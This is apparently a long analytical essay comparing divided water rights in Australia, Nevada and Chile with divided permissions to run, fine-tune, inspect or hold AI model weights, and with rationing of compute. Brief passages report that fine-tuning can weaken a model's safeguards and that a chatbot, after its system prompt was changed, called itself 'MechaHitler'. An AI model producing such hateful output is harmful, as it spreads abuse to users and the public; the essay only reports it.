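Young also reports, based on market prices, that owning a water right returned well over 15% a year in the first decade of reform. A high return to owners is not the same as a benefit to the public, since part of it comes from the rising price of a scarce asset, which a new farmer then has to pay.

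Young acknowledges Australia's mistakes, one of which shows how changing one part of a system can upset another. In some areas, early trading made droughts worse because irrigators carried too little water forward to the next year. Before trading, a farmer's unused water might have stayed in the dam, but now the farmer could sell it to someone who would use it at once. When governments let holders carry unused water over, holders had a reason to save it for a dry year, and the price of allocations doubled.

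The most thorough examination of the market is the *Murray–Darling Basin water markets inquiry* (2021) by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition regulator. The ACCC assembled records of trades since 2012 across the Basin, a river system that covers parts of several states, including Victoria. Trade there averaged more than A$1.8 billion a year. The ACCC concluded that trading had substantially benefited many water users, who could buy water in a dry season or sell some to raise money for their farms.

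Many irrigators suspected that investors were driving up prices. The ACCC found no evidence that investors had manipulated the market or used market power to raise prices in the southern part of the basin, where most rivers connect. But it found few rules on traders' conduct, inadequate regulation of insider trading and no agency overseeing trade. Professional traders and large agricultural businesses were best placed to understand such a complex market. Each additional kind of title gives holders more to keep track of, and family farms have less time for this than larger businesses do.

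The ACCC's findings on delivery are the most important for anyone thinking of dividing a right. It found that the rules for trading water in the southern basin did not always account for limits on storage and delivery, which led to congested rivers and harmed other users and the environment. One bottleneck is the Barmah Choke, a narrow stretch of the Murray. If growers below the choke buy water from farms above it, the river cannot carry all of it in the same hot week, even if every trade is valid and the water exists.

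Delivery shares do not solve this problem, because they ration an irrigation district's channels and the bottleneck is in the river that feeds them. Young had mentioned the choke six years earlier as a place that needed special trading rules. The ACCC's findings suggest that such rules had not gone far enough. The ACCC recommended better management of trade between valleys and, in the longer term, a study of markets that would coordinate trade with delivery. It also recommended that people who store water from one year to the next bear the evaporation losses. These recommendations address problems that one holder can cause for others when the titles make nobody responsible for them.

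### Young's plan for the American West

Young proposed that Nevada divide its water rights into *shares*, *allocations* and *use approvals*. A share would be a permanent claim to a proportion of the available water, and an allocation would be the water credited to that share in a season. A use approval would permit someone to take and use water at a particular place, provided that they metered it. The plan resembles Victoria's, except that the use approval covers taking water as well as using it, and delivery is not one of the main titles.

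To convert old rights into shares, Young would multiply each right's maximum volume by a number reflecting its seniority. In one version, that number is how many years in a hundred the holder could expect a full supply. The most senior holder of a right to 4 acre-feet (48 acre-inches) would get 48 × 100 = 4,800 shares. Someone with a right to the same volume who could expect a full supply in 99 years out of 100 would get 4,752. All shares would then be identical, so seniority would affect only how many each holder received.

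A public register would record who owned the shares and any mortgages on them, and an unrecorded interest would have no legal force. Water accounts would work like bank accounts, with allocations and purchases as credits, and sales and metered use as debits. Holders could save water but could not borrow against next year's supply. Anyone who overdrew an account would have 21 days to buy enough water to cover the shortfall. After that, the penalty would be three times the cost of restoring the account to zero. A farmer who was 10 acre-feet short when water cost $200 an acre-foot could cover the shortfall for $2,000 within the 21 days, or face a $6,000 penalty afterward.

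The penalty depends on meters, because officials can't otherwise tell when an account is overdrawn. It also lets them respond to overuse by charging the farmer for the water, without cancelling the farmer's shares or use approval.

Young treats return flow very differently from Colorado. Most Australian systems count only the water each farm takes, not how much it uses up. If the farm in the earlier example installed better sprinklers and spread its 100 acre-feet over more land, it might return 10 acre-feet instead of 40, leaving 30 fewer for everyone else. Managers estimate the total loss of return flow each year and reduce everyone's allocations to make up for it.

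This is much cheaper than calculating return flow farm by farm, and it rewards efficiency. But it is less fair, since Young acknowledges that a farmer who never improves an old irrigation system subsidises those who do, because the old system's return flow supplies the others. A junior user in Colorado could object to such a loss, but under Young's plan they would have to object earlier, while a board was writing the rules for the whole river.

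### Diamond Valley

Young designed the plan with a trial site in mind, Diamond Valley in central Nevada, where irrigators grow premium hay with groundwater from some 200 rotating sprinkler systems. They were pumping about 70,000 acre-feet a year, while the US Geological Survey estimated the sustainable yield at 35,000. The water table was falling two or three feet a year, and Young expected the aquifer to run dry within 30 years.

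The state was about to declare the valley a critical management area, which would give water users ten years to agree on a plan. If they failed, the state engineer, Nevada's chief water official, would have to cut pumping by seniority. Young calculated that this would stop all use under 316 rights issued after 3 June 1960 and leave the 85 older ones untouched. Young suggested instead that allocations start near current use and fall by 3.2% a year, reaching the sustainable level in 20 to 25 years.

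In 2018 a majority of the valley's rights holders petitioned for a plan that took up much of this. It converts each water right into shares, issues an allocation every year, and lets holders bank or trade what they do not use. Holders can therefore trade a year's water without selling the permanent right, but the shares stay attached to a specific piece of land. *Diamond Valley Groundwater Management Plan* (Fairbank 2022), a presentation by a senior official of Nevada's water agency, describes the shares as "not unbundled".

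The plan's formula multiplies the volume of a right by a priority factor that differs by 20% between the most senior right and the most junior. Damele reported in the local *Eureka Sentinel* that holders received 0.67 acre-feet per share in the first year. The table applies these numbers to two rights of 400 acre-feet, assuming the factor runs from 1 down to 0.8.

| | Shares | First-year water under the plan | Water if the state cut by seniority |
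|---|---|---|---|
| Most senior right | 400 | 268 | 400 |
| Most junior right | 320 | 214 | 0 |

Several senior holders sued, and a district judge agreed with them and struck down the plan. In the ruling, quoted by The Nevada Independent, the judge objected that junior users who had caused the shortage by overpumping could now dictate that senior holders no longer use their full rights.

The Nevada Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to three in *Diamond Natural Resources Protection & Conservation Association v. Diamond Valley Ranch, LLC* (2022). The statute required cuts by seniority after ten years "unless" the state had approved a management plan, and the majority inferred that an approved plan need not follow seniority. The ruling covers only critical management areas and rights acquired since 1913, because Nevada's statutes may not impair older rights. The senior holders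 also weakened their case when the court asked whether they had shown the state engineer how much water they would lose under the plan, and their lawyers said that nobody had quantified it.

The dissenters thought lawmakers would have said so plainly if they had meant to abandon a rule that had governed Nevada's water for 155 years. They also raised the question of compensation, as reported in The Nevada Independent's *Justices uphold groundwater plan in ruling that could 'significantly affect water management'*. The majority's reading of "unless" is more natural, since the statute offers a plan as an alternative to cuts by seniority. That reading does not settle whether the state owes the senior holders money, and according to Fairbank (2023), the court treated claims for compensation as premature.

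The Nevada Legislature responded the next year with *Senate Bill No. 113* (2023), which lets senior holders stay out of any future plan they have not signed. Diamond Valley's plan is exempt, but from October 2033 the state engineer must review it. If the water table has not made significant progress towards stability, the engineer must dissolve the plan and cut pumping by seniority instead.

Pumping has fallen since 2016, when irrigators pumped about 76,000 acre-feet. In 2024 they pumped 55,444 of the 68,400 acre-feet the plan allowed, Damele reports, and in 2025 they pumped about 55,000. The plan probably caused some of the decline, but rain helped in at least one year, the county's natural resources manager told Pollack (2024, *Checking in on Diamond Valley’s Groundwater Management Plan*). Many farmers have also installed sprinklers that hang close to the ground and lose less water to the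 wind. No similar valley without a plan is available for comparison.

Pumping is also still far above the sustainable yield. The state estimates that yield at 30,000 acre-feet, which is lower than the figure Young used. Even the plan's 2056 target of 34,200 acre-feet exceeds the state's estimate.

In 2024, a regional water authority used $9.6 million in federal money to buy and retire rights to 11,341 acre-feet of water a year. The wells concerned had pumped only 3,506 acre-feet that year, so the purchase reduced actual pumping by much less than the amount retired. It also prevents the owners from using the unused portion in future.

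Banking raises a similar difficulty, because the plan lets holders save unused water, while under the traditional rules years without beneficial use put a right at risk. Howard Hill owns 291 acres in the valley with rights to 1,104 acre-feet a year, and the land has grown no crops for decades. By the end of 2024 he had banked about 2,130 acre-feet, which the plan allows him to use, sell or lease.

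Supporters value banking because it rewards farmers for not pumping. Carolyn Bailey, whose family farms in the valley and was among those who sued, objected in 2018 that "there is no extra water" to bank. When a farmer banks water that would otherwise have been pumped, it stays in the aquifer, less some natural loss, and can be pumped later. But Hill's credits come from land that was using no water, so they add to future demand without any new saving. Even a register that correctly records who owns each acre-foot can list rights to more water than the aquifer can spare.

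### Chile's two kinds of right

Australia divided its titles by the stages water passes through on the way to a field. Chile's Water Code of 1981 instead distinguished rights by whether their holders use water up. A *consumptive* right lets its holder use up all the water it covers, with no duty to return any. A *non-consumptive* right requires its holder to return the water in the manner the title specifies. The typical holders of non-consumptive rights are hydroelectric companies, whose turbines need water to flow through them but do not consume it.

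The division seems to let two users share the same water without conflict. A power company upstream could hold a non-consumptive right to 100 acre-feet, and a farm downstream could hold a consumptive right to the same water. The company runs the water through its turbines and returns it, and the farm then uses it on its crops.

The farm needs its water in summer, but the company may prefer to store the summer snowmelt behind a dam and release it in winter, when electricity sells for more. The farm's crops would then die even though the company returns all 100 acre-feet over the year. A similar conflict can arise within a day if the company holds water back until electricity demand peaks in the evening and then releases it faster than the farm's ditch can take it.

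Chile's code forbids holders to take or return water in a way that harms other people's rights, including when they can use it. But this general duty does not specify how much water a dam operator must release on a given day in January. If the title doesn't either, the power company and the farmers have to negotiate, and if they cannot agree, a judge has to decide. Irrigators and power companies have fought over releases on rivers such as the Maule and the Biobío.

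Later reforms mostly addressed other problems. Under the 1981 code, holders paid nothing for rights they did not use, and power companies accumulated many of them. A 2005 law charged a fee for unused rights and required the state to set minimum flows to protect the environment when it granted new rights. A 2022 reform gave priority to drinking water and sanitation, limited new rights to terms of up to 30 years and meant holders could lose rights they left unused.

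Young's plan contains a remedy for the kind of vagueness that troubled Chile, although it was written for trades between parts of a river. The remedy is a fixed conversion rate, so that, for example, 100 acre-feet sold from one stretch to another become 80 on arrival. Under a rule that only forbids harm to third parties, anyone can delay a trade by arguing about what counts as harm. A fixed rate removes that argument once it is in force. The rate may be wrong, and a board may have to revise it, but until then everyone knows which rate applies.

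Victoria's delivery share has this precision, with a daily delivery rate that applies when the channel is crowded and a fee for leaving it. Chile defined what the company and the farm could each do with the water but often didn't specify when the company had to release it to the farm. When a right is divided, the people who hold its parts have to deal with each other in new ways. Unless the titles or the rules behind them specify what the holders owe each other, one holder can comply with the terms of a title and still make another's worthless.

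## Inference, fine-tuning and weight access as separate permissions

Chilean power companies could return all the water they used and still ruin farms downstream, because their water rights often didn't specify when they had to release it. Permissions to use an AI model can have similar gaps. A hospital that pays for a year's access may find that the provider replaces the model with a newer version after six months, or that the hospital cannot take away a version trained on its own records. A clear permission would state what the holder can do, what the provider keeps and what the holder still has when the permission ends.

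The table defines six permissions. Companies already grant most of them in some form, but the definitions are proposals rather than settled usage.

| Permission | What the holder can do | What the provider keeps | What is left when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference | Send inputs to the model and use the outputs | The weights, the choice of version, and the ability to record, filter and refuse requests | Outputs already received |
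| Hosted fine-tuning | Have the provider train a version on the holder's data | The original weights and the trained version | The holder's own data |
| Fine-tuning one's own copy | Train the copy on data of the holder's choosing | Its own copy and its legal rights | The altered version, unless the holder deletes it |
| Weight inspection | Examine the weights and the model's internal workings without taking a copy | Every copy, and control of the machines | Notes and findings |
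| Weight possession | Keep a usable copy on machines the holder controls | Its own copy and its legal rights | The whole model, unless the holder deletes it |
| Weight redistribution | Give copies to other people | Its own copy and its legal rights | The copies other people have received |

The first row covers only inference on the provider's machines. A hospital that runs its own copy does the same computation, but the provider can no longer record, filter or refuse its requests.

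### Limits on running a model

A provider that hosts a model can identify users, limit how fast they send requests and block them at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). It can also change the model without notice. A hospital that has tested one version on its own patient files would therefore want a permission that specifies that version, or at least requires the provider to warn it before changing the model.

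Permission to run a model can also be limited by volume and purpose. Providers usually measure volume in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Suppose a hospital is allowed to use 50 million tokens a month to summarise patient files. If each file and its summary total 8,000 tokens and doctors request 200 summaries a day, the hospital uses 48 million tokens in a 30-day month and stays within its limit.

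Purpose is harder to measure. If the billing department starts using the same account to draft letters to insurers, the token count will rise, but someone has to read the requests or ask the hospital to find out why. A limit on purpose can also cover what customers do with the outputs. For example, it can forbid *distillation*, which means training another model on the outputs so that it acquires similar abilities.

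Companies sometimes limit both the volume and the purpose of use, even for weights that anyone can download. Meta's licence for its Llama models, as Nobel and colleagues describe it, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, and an attached policy lists prohibited uses. Meta doesn't host the downloaded copies, so it cannot count the tokens they process. It chose monthly users as its measure of volume, which outsiders can estimate from a company's size.

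### Why fine-tuning needs its own permission

Inference leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning produces a different model. *Full-parameter* fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and creates a new file about as large as the original. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an *adapter*, a much smaller set of numbers that modifies the weights' effect when the model runs.

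Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers, or matrices. A LoRA adapter is small because it represents the change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, for example, has 25 million entries. The two thin matrices might be 5,000 by 8 and 8 by 5,000, which together have 80,000 entries, about 0.3% as many. Multiplying them gives an adjustment for each of the 25 million entries.

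A customer can use either method on its own machines or, if the provider offers it, on the provider's. In hosted fine-tuning, the hospital uploads examples of good summaries, the provider trains the model on them, and the hospital sends its requests to the new version. The provider can reject the examples, test the new version before anyone uses it and delete it later. If the hospital fine-tunes its own copy, it makes these decisions itself.

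Fine-tuning should require its own permission, rather than count as one more permitted use of a model, mainly because tests of the original model may no longer apply to the altered one. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even on a hosted model and even if the customer means no harm. Unlike an odd request, which affects one conversation, a change to the weights can affect every answer the new version gives.

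One objection is that customers can change a model's behaviour dramatically without any training, through the standing instructions in a system prompt. Nobel and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok. The company instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days it was calling itself "MechaHitler". Changes to system prompts therefore deserve attention as well as fine-tuning.

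A provider can read and remove a system prompt, but nobody can tell what an adapter does by reading its numbers, so the provider has to test the altered model again. Fine-tuning can also store some of the customer's data in the weights. Solaiman and colleagues warn that sensitive training data can leak, so a hospital that trains a model on patient records needs to know who can run the result and who will delete it. A permission that covered only inference would not need to address these questions.

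Cost is unlikely to keep fine-tuning rare. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which two hours of LoRA training on a small Llama model cost about $3 in computing. The engineering took far more effort than that figure suggests, but a hospital with a capable data team could afford it.

Permission to fine-tune a model does not necessarily include permission to run the result. Customers can fine-tune Qwen3.7-Plus on Alibaba Cloud, but the company's *Introduction to model fine-tuning* tells them to contact their business manager if they want to deploy the fine-tuned model. A provider could use such a step to test an altered model before anyone relies on it.

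### Inspecting, possessing and redistributing weights

Some people need to look inside a model but don't need a copy. Solaiman and colleagues say that interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often requires the weights. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) lists inspecting weights and modifying them as different kinds of access. A developer could let a researcher study a model's weights on the developer's machines without letting the researcher change them.

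Possession means controlling a complete, readable copy of the model and having the code that runs it. An encrypted file without the key does not count. Possession does not include permission to redistribute, so a hospital might be allowed to keep a model but not to share it with a nearby clinic.

Software companies have long made similar distinctions in their licences. Nobel and colleagues describe "source-available" licences, under which anyone can read a program's code but needs the developer's consent to modify it, redistribute it or use it commercially. These licences show that the law can treat these acts separately, although in practice anyone who can download the code can also copy it.

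### What possession brings with it

A provider could give a hospital a model's weights under a contract that allows the hospital only to run them. But a hospital with a usable copy can also fine-tune it, inspect it and pass it on, so the restriction depends on how well the contract is enforced.

The cost of hardware does limit what the hospital can do. Solaiman and colleagues estimate the requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024. Loading it in compressed form takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 for the chips alone. Full-parameter fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. Each chip has 80 gigabytes, so this would require 41 chips, costing more than $1 million.

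Smaller models need much less. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up 65.5 gigabytes, according to its download page. Solaiman and colleagues suggest allowing about 20% more memory than the model's size to run it. That comes to 78.6 gigabytes, which just fits on one H100. Longer inputs would need more memory. A hospital could also rent chips by the hour, or train an adapter instead of all the weights. A provider that hands over weights should therefore not count on hardware costs to prevent fine-tuning.

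Hosted inference gives the customer much less power. The hospital can send requests, but it cannot alter the weights or copy them. Attackers can sometimes extract information about a model through its API, and Kembery and Reed advise companies to consider how much someone with access to one part of a model could learn about the other parts. Even so, an ordinary customer of a hosted service has neither the legal right nor the practical ability to fine-tune the model or hold its weights.

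Hosted fine-tuning does not require possession either, and permission to fine-tune a model does not always include permission to run the original. In late 2025, Microsoft's cloud catalogue listed Alibaba's *qwen3-32b* for fine-tuning only, so customers could not run the unaltered model there. They could presumably run the versions they had trained, since the training would otherwise be pointless.

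Having one of these permissions therefore doesn't mean having the others. A customer may be allowed to run a hosted model but not fine-tune it, or to fine-tune it but not run the original version. Possession is the exception, because anyone who holds the weights can in practice also run and fine-tune the model.

### An adapter the customer has trained

Suppose a hospital downloads Qwen3-32B, trains an adapter on its own discharge letters and wants Alibaba to run the combination. Alibaba Cloud allows this for Qwen3-32B and several other open models, according to its *Model Import* page. Customers can upload LoRA adapters but not fully fine-tuned models. The hospital would use one permission to fine-tune its own copy and another to run the result on Alibaba's machines.

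An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, so holding an adapter is different from holding the model. If Alibaba stopped hosting the model with the adapter, the hospital could attach the adapter to its own copy of Qwen3-32B and continue using both. With a closed model, the hospital could not do this even if the provider let it take the adapter, because it would have no copy of the model.

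Unlike an adapter, a fully fine-tuned version is a complete model, so a provider that let customers take one away would be giving them possession of something very close to the original. "You own what you train" therefore promises far more for a fully fine-tuned model than for an adapter, and a contract should make clear which it covers.

An adapter can also lose its value while the hospital still has permission to use it. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that adapters trained for one version of a model can perform worse after the developer updates it. A provider could keep its promise to run the hospital's adapter for three years and still make it worthless by retiring the version it fits. A good permission would specify how long that version will remain available.

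### A model on the customer's isolated servers

Hospitals sometimes keep sensitive systems on servers without internet access. Suppose a provider installs a closed model on such a server and calls the contract a "licence to run". Solaiman and colleagues distinguish *local hosting*, on the user's own hardware, from *managed hosting*, on machines run by another organisation. By that distinction, the hospital hosts the model locally, but this doesn't settle whether it possesses the weights.

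The hospital should count as holding the model if it could copy the model and run it elsewhere. If its administrators can read the weight files, it has possession in practice, even though the contract permits only inference. If the provider instead supplies a sealed machine that keeps the weights encrypted, the hospital has no usable copy, and its permission is closer to hosted inference even though the machine is on site.

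The server's location still affects how much control the provider keeps. On an isolated machine, the provider cannot see requests, count tokens or block a user unless it built those functions in beforehand. The hospital also has an assurance that hosted customers lack, that nobody can change its model without its knowledge. Conversely, a hospital that rents a bare server in a distant data centre and loads downloaded weights onto it possesses the model even though it owns none of the hardware.

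### An evaluator at the developer's site

Governments and independent researchers test models before and after release. According to Nobel and colleagues, OpenAI makes weights accessible to select research institutes, such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, under strict control. In a simple version, an evaluator would study the model on the developer's machines at its offices and leave with only her notes.

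The evaluator has permission to inspect the weights and, for most purposes, to run the model on test inputs. If she also wants to find out how the model behaves after further training, she needs permission to fine-tune a test copy, which she can do without taking the weights away. She would then be permitted to inspect the model and fine-tune it on the host's systems, but not to possess or redistribute it.

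Inspecting a model's weights stays separate from possessing them only as long as the developer prevents copying, since a 65.5-gigabyte weight file can fit on a portable drive. The developer also cannot take back what an inspector has learned. If the findings are sensitive, a duty of confidentiality has to continue after the permission to inspect ends.

### Three published ways to divide access

Kembery and Reed divide access by the kind of use and by the user. They call each way of making part of a model available, such as chat or fine-tuning, an *access style*. An *access regime* is the whole set of styles a company grants across all its users. For example, a company might give the weights to a government institute, fine-tuning through an API to trusted researchers, and a chat window to the public.

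They propose that companies record these decisions in a grid that pairs four groups of users (governments and their safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public) with four access styles (chat, requests through an API, fine-tuning through an API, and downloading the weights). For each of the sixteen combinations, the company would mark how strong the evidence is that access would be safe and beneficial. It would also commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking access, and take particular care with downloads, which it may be unable to retract.

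The grid is the closest of the three schemes to a set of separate permissions, but it is too coarse for the hard cases. The evaluator would not fit, because the only column for weights covers downloading them, although Kembery and Reed mention inspection elsewhere. The hospital would not fit well either, because it would have to count as a trusted partner or as a member of the public, and the two might get very different access.

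Solaiman and colleagues divide access to a released model by what people need to use it. *Resourcing* covers computing and its cost, *technical usability* includes interfaces and the skill to use them, and *utility* includes features such as the languages a model handles. A small clinic might be legally permitted to run Llama 3.1 405B and still lack access in this sense because it cannot afford the chips. The scheme helps in judging how much a permission is worth to its holder, but it does not specify who may do what.

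Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components and give each its own scale of openness. The scale for weights runs from fully closed, to access for selected institutes, to release under a restrictive licence, to release under a permissive licence. This single scale covers both who receives the weights and what the recipients may do with them. An institute that inspects weights on site would be at the same point on the scale as one that takes a copy away.

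Their survey of leading models has a similar limitation. It shows which components outsiders can obtain, but not what they can do with a model when the provider keeps every component. It lists the weights and inference code of Alibaba's Qwen3 as public under a permissive licence, and its training data and training code as private. It lists all seven surveyed items for Anthropic's Claude 4 as private, yet customers could run Claude 4 through an API.

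Nobel and colleagues describe how the components depend on one another. An open model that runs only on scarce proprietary chips is less open than it looks, and an application with open code is still limited by any closed model it uses. Permissions depend on other components in the same way. A hospital permitted to possess a model also needs the code and chips to run it, so a provider that withheld the code would make possession much less useful.

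### What Microsoft and OpenAI divided

Large commercial agreements also divide rights in models. In October 2025, OpenAI signed new terms with Microsoft, its main partner since 2019. According to OpenAI's summary (2025), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would last through 2030 or until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, whichever came first.

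OpenAI's summary also lists what does not count as research: model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and intellectual property related to data centres. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. If a panel had verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the research methods but kept its rights to the models, presumably including the weights and the code to run and fine-tune them.

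This is good evidence that companies can set different end dates for different rights in the same technology, but weaker evidence that they separate the three permissions. Weights, inference code and fine-tuning code are listed separately, but Microsoft keeps all three together. The list also names things rather than permitted acts, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft may, for example, give the weights to anyone else.

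Other terms come closer to permissions for particular acts. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power. These terms restrict a purpose by limiting the amount of computing power, although OpenAI described the limits as far above what leading models then required. The agreement also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which suggests that even a developer may need a partner's agreement before it redistributes its own weights.

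In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement. Microsoft announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. In Hohfeld's terms, Microsoft kept its privilege of using the models but gave up its claim that OpenAI not license them to others. The announcement does not list weights or code separately, so it is unclear whether the amendment changed the terms that cover them.

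### One model, free and for sale

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B shows the separation more clearly, because the company both gives the model away and sells access to it. Anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

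Alibaba also runs the model for paying customers. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3-32b* page lists fine-tuning as a separate capability of the hosted model in its Beijing region, where customers can choose between full-parameter training and LoRA. The company charges separately for training and deployment. Alibaba Cloud's *Training and deployment pricing* gives the training fee as the number of tokens in the training data, multiplied by the number of passes through it and the price per token. A hospital that trained on two million tokens of discharge letters with three passes would pay for six million tokens. It would then have to pay to deploy the new version before it could send it any requests.

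According to Alibaba Cloud's *Dedicated Deployment Overview*, a customer can end a deployment by selecting the service in a control panel and taking it offline or deleting it, after which the charges stop. The hospital then no longer has a hosted service, but it can still download the original weights for free.

Paying for a hosted version of a free model can make sense because it saves the customer from buying and maintaining chips. Xu and colleagues use Qwen3-32B to distinguish hosting from access to the weights. A customer can download the weights and run them independently without buying Alibaba's managed service, or use the service without handling the weights.

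Alibaba can sell a customer inference without fine-tuning, and Microsoft could sell fine-tuning without inference on the original model. But neither company can control what the customer does with Qwen3-32B by selling these services separately. If Alibaba refused to fine-tune the model for a hospital, the hospital could download the weights and fine-tune it elsewhere. The same refusal would restrict the hospital much more if the model were closed, because the hospital would have no other copy to train.

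## How far the water categories fit AI access

The water terms won't carry over to AI unchanged, because a hospital that Alibaba turns away can get Qwen3-32B elsewhere, while a farmer whose state refuses him water has no other river to draw from. How well the terms fit depends on what stands in for the water, which could be the model's weights or the chips that run the model. A third option is to leave out the water and compare only how the rules treat people who don't hold the permission. All three comparisons are constructed rather than established.

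### The weights as the water

The obvious mapping treats holding the weights as diversion, fine-tuning as consumptive use, and hosted inference as instream use. Under it, a hospital that downloads Qwen3-32B is like a farm that diverts water from a river, while one that sends requests to Alibaba's servers is like a kayaker, who uses the river without removing any water.

The water categories fit AI access in one important way, because taking water or a model from its source changes who controls it. Officials can gauge the water in a river, but past the headgate the farmer decides which field gets it. A provider likewise loses control over requests when a customer downloads the weights. People can also use water or a model without removing it from its source. Colorado's courts long refused to recognise a right in water that nobody had diverted, and a regulator that counted only downloads as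 access would similarly overlook every hospital that relies on a hosted model.

The water categories don't match AI access on quantity. When the farm diverts 100 acre-feet, the river carries 100 acre-feet less below the headgate, but a download leaves the provider's file complete. Fine-tuning is an even worse fit for consumption, because the original model survives it. A Colorado court can ask how much of a farm's water the crops used up, but fine-tuning never uses up any of the model. Even a hospital that overwrote its only copy could download another, and after a thousand hospitals had fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, the next one could still start from the same model.

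The categories also depend on one another differently in water and in AI. A farm cannot consume water it has not taken, but a customer can fine-tune a hosted model without holding it. Colorado's instream rights need priority dates because a new diversion upstream could dry out the reach they protect. Downloading a model, by contrast, takes nothing from the people using the hosted version, though those users do compete with one another for time on the chips.

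### Computing capacity as the water

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) divides the resources behind AI into layers and calls computing capacity, or *compute*, the most clearly rival. When a chip spends an hour on one hospital's files, no other hospital can use that hour. Compute is also simpler to ration than a river because it is easy to meter and to deny.

The rivalry between users has a threshold, though. A rack of chips answers many requests together, and it must read the model's weights from memory whether it is serving one user or several hundred. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, with 8,000-token requests and 1,000-token answers. It calculates that, before accounting for the inefficiencies of real hardware, a batch of *B* requests takes about 869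 + 0.5*B* milliseconds if *B* is below roughly 870, and 1.5*B* milliseconds above that.

Going from 100 users to 200 therefore lengthens a batch only from 919 milliseconds to 969, so the rack does nearly twice the work and the first hundred users barely notice. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 lengthens it from 1.5 seconds to 3, so everyone's service is half as fast. With 25,000 tokens of input, the threshold drops to about 130 users, so long requests, which are typical of AI agents, cause scarcity with far fewer users.

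AI companies rationed capacity during 2026. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude complained that they were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours. A Claude subscription therefore resembles an Australian water share, whose owner keeps the same title while the amount of water it delivers varies with conditions.

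Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the autumn that the company's cloud business had sold out of capacity for 2026 and largely for 2027, though it always keeps some for customers who have not booked ahead (The Information, *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*). But engineers reported trouble getting even ordinary machines on demand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

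Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about 10-fold. If the two were equal today, then a year from now demand at current prices would be nearly three times capacity. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders don't know how large the models behind the demand are.

More recent evidence is mixed. Compute, like water, can be scarce in one place and plentiful in another. Rents for two of Nvidia's best chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for most contracts, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in a Chinese financial news report, 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). The report attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. Elon Musk said that groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some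 tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports. His company SpaceX rents out chips, so he is not a neutral source. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers describe AI startups that committed to more servers than they needed.

### Two ways to share a shortage

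Suppose a provider has promised three customers a total of 100 million tokens an hour, and a power failure cuts its capacity to 60 million. It could serve the oldest contract first, as under prior appropriation, or give each customer 60% of what it was promised, as Victoria does with water shares of the same class.

| Customer, oldest contract first | Promised (millions) | Oldest first | Equal percentage |
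|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Insurer | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| University | 20 | 0 | 12 |

If the hospital needs at least 40 million to keep its wards supplied with summaries and the university's work can wait until night, serving the oldest contract first gives a good result, but only because of the order in which the customers happened to sign. If the university had signed first and the hospital last, the hospital would get 10 million. Cutting every customer by the same percentage leaves the hospital 10 million short regardless of when it signed. If customers can trade, the hospital could buy 10 million of the university's 12 million and reach 40 million.

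In *Governing Water* (2008), the property scholar Henry Smith (not the Smith who studied Colorado's instream rights) gives a reason to prefer priority over equal sharing. If users share a stream equally, each newcomer reduces everyone's share, and the shares may become too small to use. Under priority, a newcomer leaves the existing shares alone but runs a greater risk of getting nothing. The argument applies well to chips, since a service at a fifth of its normal speed may be useless in an emergency department.

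AI companies seem to use both approaches. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute, told Scientific American that they currently prefer to limit everybody's use rather than raise prices, so that all customers get some service. This is closer to cutting everyone's share by an equal percentage. The rental of whole clusters of chips is closer to priority. For most of 2026, well-financed companies had reserved nearly all new chips under contracts of up to five years, and latecomers could find little to rent for shorter terms. But these companies got priority by having money and signing early, and they did not have to put the chips to beneficial use to keep it.

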